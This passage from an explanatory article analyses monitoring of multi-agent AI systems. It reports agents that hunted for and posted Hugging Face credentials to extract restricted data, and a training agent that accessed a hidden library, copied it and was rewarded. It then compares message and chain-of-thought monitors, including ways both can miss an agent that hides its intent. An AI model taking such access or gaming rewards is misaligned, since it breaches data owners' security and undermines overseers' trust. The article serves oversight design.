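The reverse happened with mailboxes, the folders where agents collected messages addressed to them. METR believes two agents invented mailboxes independently, because the second agent's reasoning describes a new idea for dealing with an overcrowded board. The board alone suggests that the second agent copied the first, since one mailbox appeared there on the evening of 9 July and another about five hours later. A later agent's reasoning shows that it did copy the idea.

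Only the messages connected one agent's work to another's. The search for credentials began on 9 July, when the board's founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had a login. The agent that posted credentials the next day was probably working on an assignment from a third agent. After a fourth agent posted instructions for extracting data from a Hugging Face server, the third agent dropped its other work and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

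No single chain of thought covers all of this. The agent that found the credentials wrote "Need immediately report to MARB" in its chain of thought, but a reader would have needed the board to learn who MARB was and what it did next.

Some misconduct, however, produces no messages, so a message monitor cannot detect it. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, for example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found such cases by reviewing chains of thought and other records from past runs.

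### Would reading the reasoning have stopped the attack?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, the company's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on internal coding work and didn't cover research runs like these. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitor finds something concerning, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

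OpenAI's retrospective claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but METR, which didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, hasn't confirmed it. OpenAI developed its current system after learning what had happened, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. The monitor also reads agents' actions, so the result wouldn't show how much the reasoning alone contributed.

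The claim isn't evidence that chains of thought would have given an earlier warning than messages. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at about 04:38 on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, its monitor would have raised the alarm by 04:38 on 10 July. The board's founder had asked for Hugging Face credentials about 20 hours before that, and the board's first message came about nine hours before that request. Someone who read and understood the board could have given at least as much warning as OpenAI claims for its monitor.

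A fairer test would give one monitor the messages, another the chains of thought, and a third both. It would test all three on the July records and on ordinary runs from the same period. OpenAI could then publish when each monitor raised its first alarm and how often it raised a false one.

### Using both

Suppose the invoice firm can get chains of thought and tests two monitors on the same 1,000 planted attacks. The message monitor misses 30% and the chain-of-thought monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss

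0.30 × 0.20 = 6%.

But if every attack that gets past the chain-of-thought monitor also gets past the message monitor, both miss 20%. The overlap matters as much as the two separate rates:

| How the misses are related | Attacks that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 60 |
| They have a correlation of 0.3 | 115 |
| They coincide as much as possible | 200 |

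In the last row, the message monitor catches none of the attacks that the chain-of-thought monitor missed, though it can still show which agents were involved. To find out which row applies, the firm can count how many attacks the message monitor caught among the 200 that the chain-of-thought monitor missed.

Both monitors are likely to miss the same things if they run on the same model, if an agent is careful in both its messages and its chain of thought, or if it acts on a habit it never writes down. Using different models would help with the first problem. For the other two, the firm would need evidence from outside the messages and the chain of thought, such as the receipts.

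Anyone running both monitors also has to decide what to do when only one raises an alarm. If one monitor catches 70% of attacks, the other catches 80%, and their misses are independent, then investigating every alarm misses only 6% of attacks. But if the message monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs and the chain-of-thought monitor 1%, this policy also means investigating about 3% of harmless runs. Acting only when both monitors raise an alarm catches 56% of attacks (0.70 × 0.80) and reduces false alarms to about 0.02%, if those are independent too. One alarm could therefore be enough for a closer look, while stopping a job automatically might require two.

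Reading every chain of thought may cost too much. The firm could run the message monitor on every message, use its alarms to choose which chains of thought to read, and also read a random sample from subagents whose messages look harmless. Without the random sample, the firm would never read the delivery subagent's reasoning, because nothing in its report looked suspicious. When a subagent's chain of thought reveals a problem, the messages show which other subagents relied on its work.

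The two monitors should reach their first verdicts separately, so that a persuasive chain of thought doesn't influence how the firm reads the message.

The error rates will change when the model changes. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning and the chain-of-thought monitor's miss rate doubles to 40%, both monitors would miss 12% of attacks instead of 6%, assuming their misses are independent. If their misses coincide, that share could reach 30%. The firm would have to repeat the test with each new model, even if the messages looked the same.
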